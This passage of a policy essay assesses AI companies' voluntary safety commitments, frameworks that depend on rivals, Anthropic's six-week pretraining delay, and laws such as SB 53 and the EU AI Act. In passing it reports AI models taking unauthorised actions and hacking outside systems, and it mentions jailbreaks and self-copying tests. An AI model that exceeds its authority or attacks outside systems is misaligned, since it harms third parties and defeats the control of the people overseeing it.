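A yes-or-no score is also a poor measure of how well a company kept a commitment. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. The commitment was so vague that these programs arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

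### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several safety frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor does not match them. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind's framework also made its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

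The companies reason that if criminals can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, one company's safeguards protect few people and lose it customers. OpenAI also attached conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Even so, such clauses make every company's promise depend on the least careful developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has five rivals and each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Once one company has relaxed its safeguards in response, the others can cite it too. The company that wants to invoke the clause also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

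The clauses do have the advantage of honesty. OpenAI has promised to announce when it responds to competition, whereas a company that promised never to respond might break that promise without saying so.

### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured, for research on controlling superhuman AI | Disbanded the team in May 2024; Fortune reported that it never received that share |
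| xAI | February 2025: final safety framework within three months | Published in August 2025 |
| Google | Publish safety information for major new models | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after its release in March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Stricter safeguards once a model might help people make biological weapons | Applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped as a promise to act alone in February 2026 |
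| Anthropic | September 2026: give embedded outside evaluators access similar to employees' | Work with evaluators had begun by November 2026 |

Google explained the late report by calling the first release experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI said its work on controlling superhuman AI would continue in other teams. That was harder for outsiders to check than whether the work received a fifth of the company's computing power.

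Anthropic's February 2026 change is the clearest example of a diluted pledge among these, because the promise to pause had been central to its policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. BP had similarly dropped its promise to produce less oil when keeping it became expensive and rivals had promised less.

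Anthropic nevertheless later stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It disclosed the pause in September 2026. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

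### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

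Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

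These claims are compatible because they are about different things. A six-week pause in pretraining can erase a good part of a company's lead over rivals. But its researchers keep working during the pause, and if they find better methods, the later run can produce a better model and make up most of the lost time. The group estimates that 42 days without pretraining delay dangerous capabilities by about 5 to 7 percent of that time.

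The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress might unfold, and the group that made it wants a much longer slowdown. The estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

Anthropic's other new measure may slow progress more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays can add up because the wait applies to each new model.

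Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates the effect at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Anthropic has therefore adopted less than a quarter of the restraint its chief executive recommends for everyone. The gap probably reflects a fear of falling behind rivals, although a company trying something new might start small anyway.

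The six-week delay is better evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than of reliability, because Anthropic announced it after deciding on it and was not bound by any promise to delay. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause alone, so starting the run in November as planned would not have broken a commitment.

### What law now enforces

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to write and publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The framework must describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, the commitment on which companies scored worst. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

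SB 53 still lets companies write their own promises. A company that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That prevents quiet changes like those many firms made to their climate targets, but a company can avoid a violation by lowering its standard first. The maximum fine is also small. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times that fine.

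The European Union has stronger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine companies from August 2026 up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

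American federal arrangements are harder to describe because the main document is secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but this was changed after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

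On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

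This gives the voluntary framework a real backstop, but a poor one for enforcing particular promises. American drug makers knew exactly which words to delete from their antibiotic labels and what would follow, but an AI company can't know which conduct will lead the government to intervene. The public also can't tell whether officials acted for safety reasons. Heath (2026), *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, also objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

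### Scores on the six tests

The table applies the tests from the earlier pledges.

| Commitment | Precise target | Outside measurement | Consequence | Cost to firm | Rivals covered | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | No | Partly | No | Low | Partly | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | Partly | No | Low until a model is too risky, then high | Partly | Partly, since 2025 |
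| Companies' own frameworks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Low until a model is too risky, then high | No | Partly |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Low | Partly | Partly |

None of the four clearly passes any test. The accord might do better on outside measurement if its evaluators are independent and publish what they find, but its single page doesn't specify most of that. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

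The cost column may be the most worrying. Publishing a framework or joining a forum costs little, so early compliance is weak evidence of what a company will do when it has to hold back a valuable model. Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, which makes any long delay in releasing a model expensive.

### Useful first step or substitute for law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments told Transformer that such pledges are faster and more flexible than legislation and give policymakers prototypes of possible rules. SB 53 fits this argument, since it requires the kind of framework that companies had already begun to write voluntarily.

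Amodei adds that responsible companies can lead others to adopt their safety practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. But he offers only his own experience as evidence, and the approach works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy.

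Critics doubt that companies can restrain themselves when it matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks that is a reason not to let the industry police itself. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. An embedded evaluator can discover that a company has ignored a risk, but can't make the company stop.

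The two sides disagree less about law than this suggests. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects many problems with that power but supports it too, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in 2024 that voluntary testing would eventually have to give way to "external assessments with teeth".

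The case that the 2026 accord could delay a law is stronger. Basu says it makes self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". British ministers used a tobacco agreement in the same way in 1971, citing it as a reason to oppose a bill.

But the accord does not seem to have stopped any federal bill that was close to passing. The administration had already been reluctant to regulate for months. Trump refused to sign the first version of the June order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). The White House is also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
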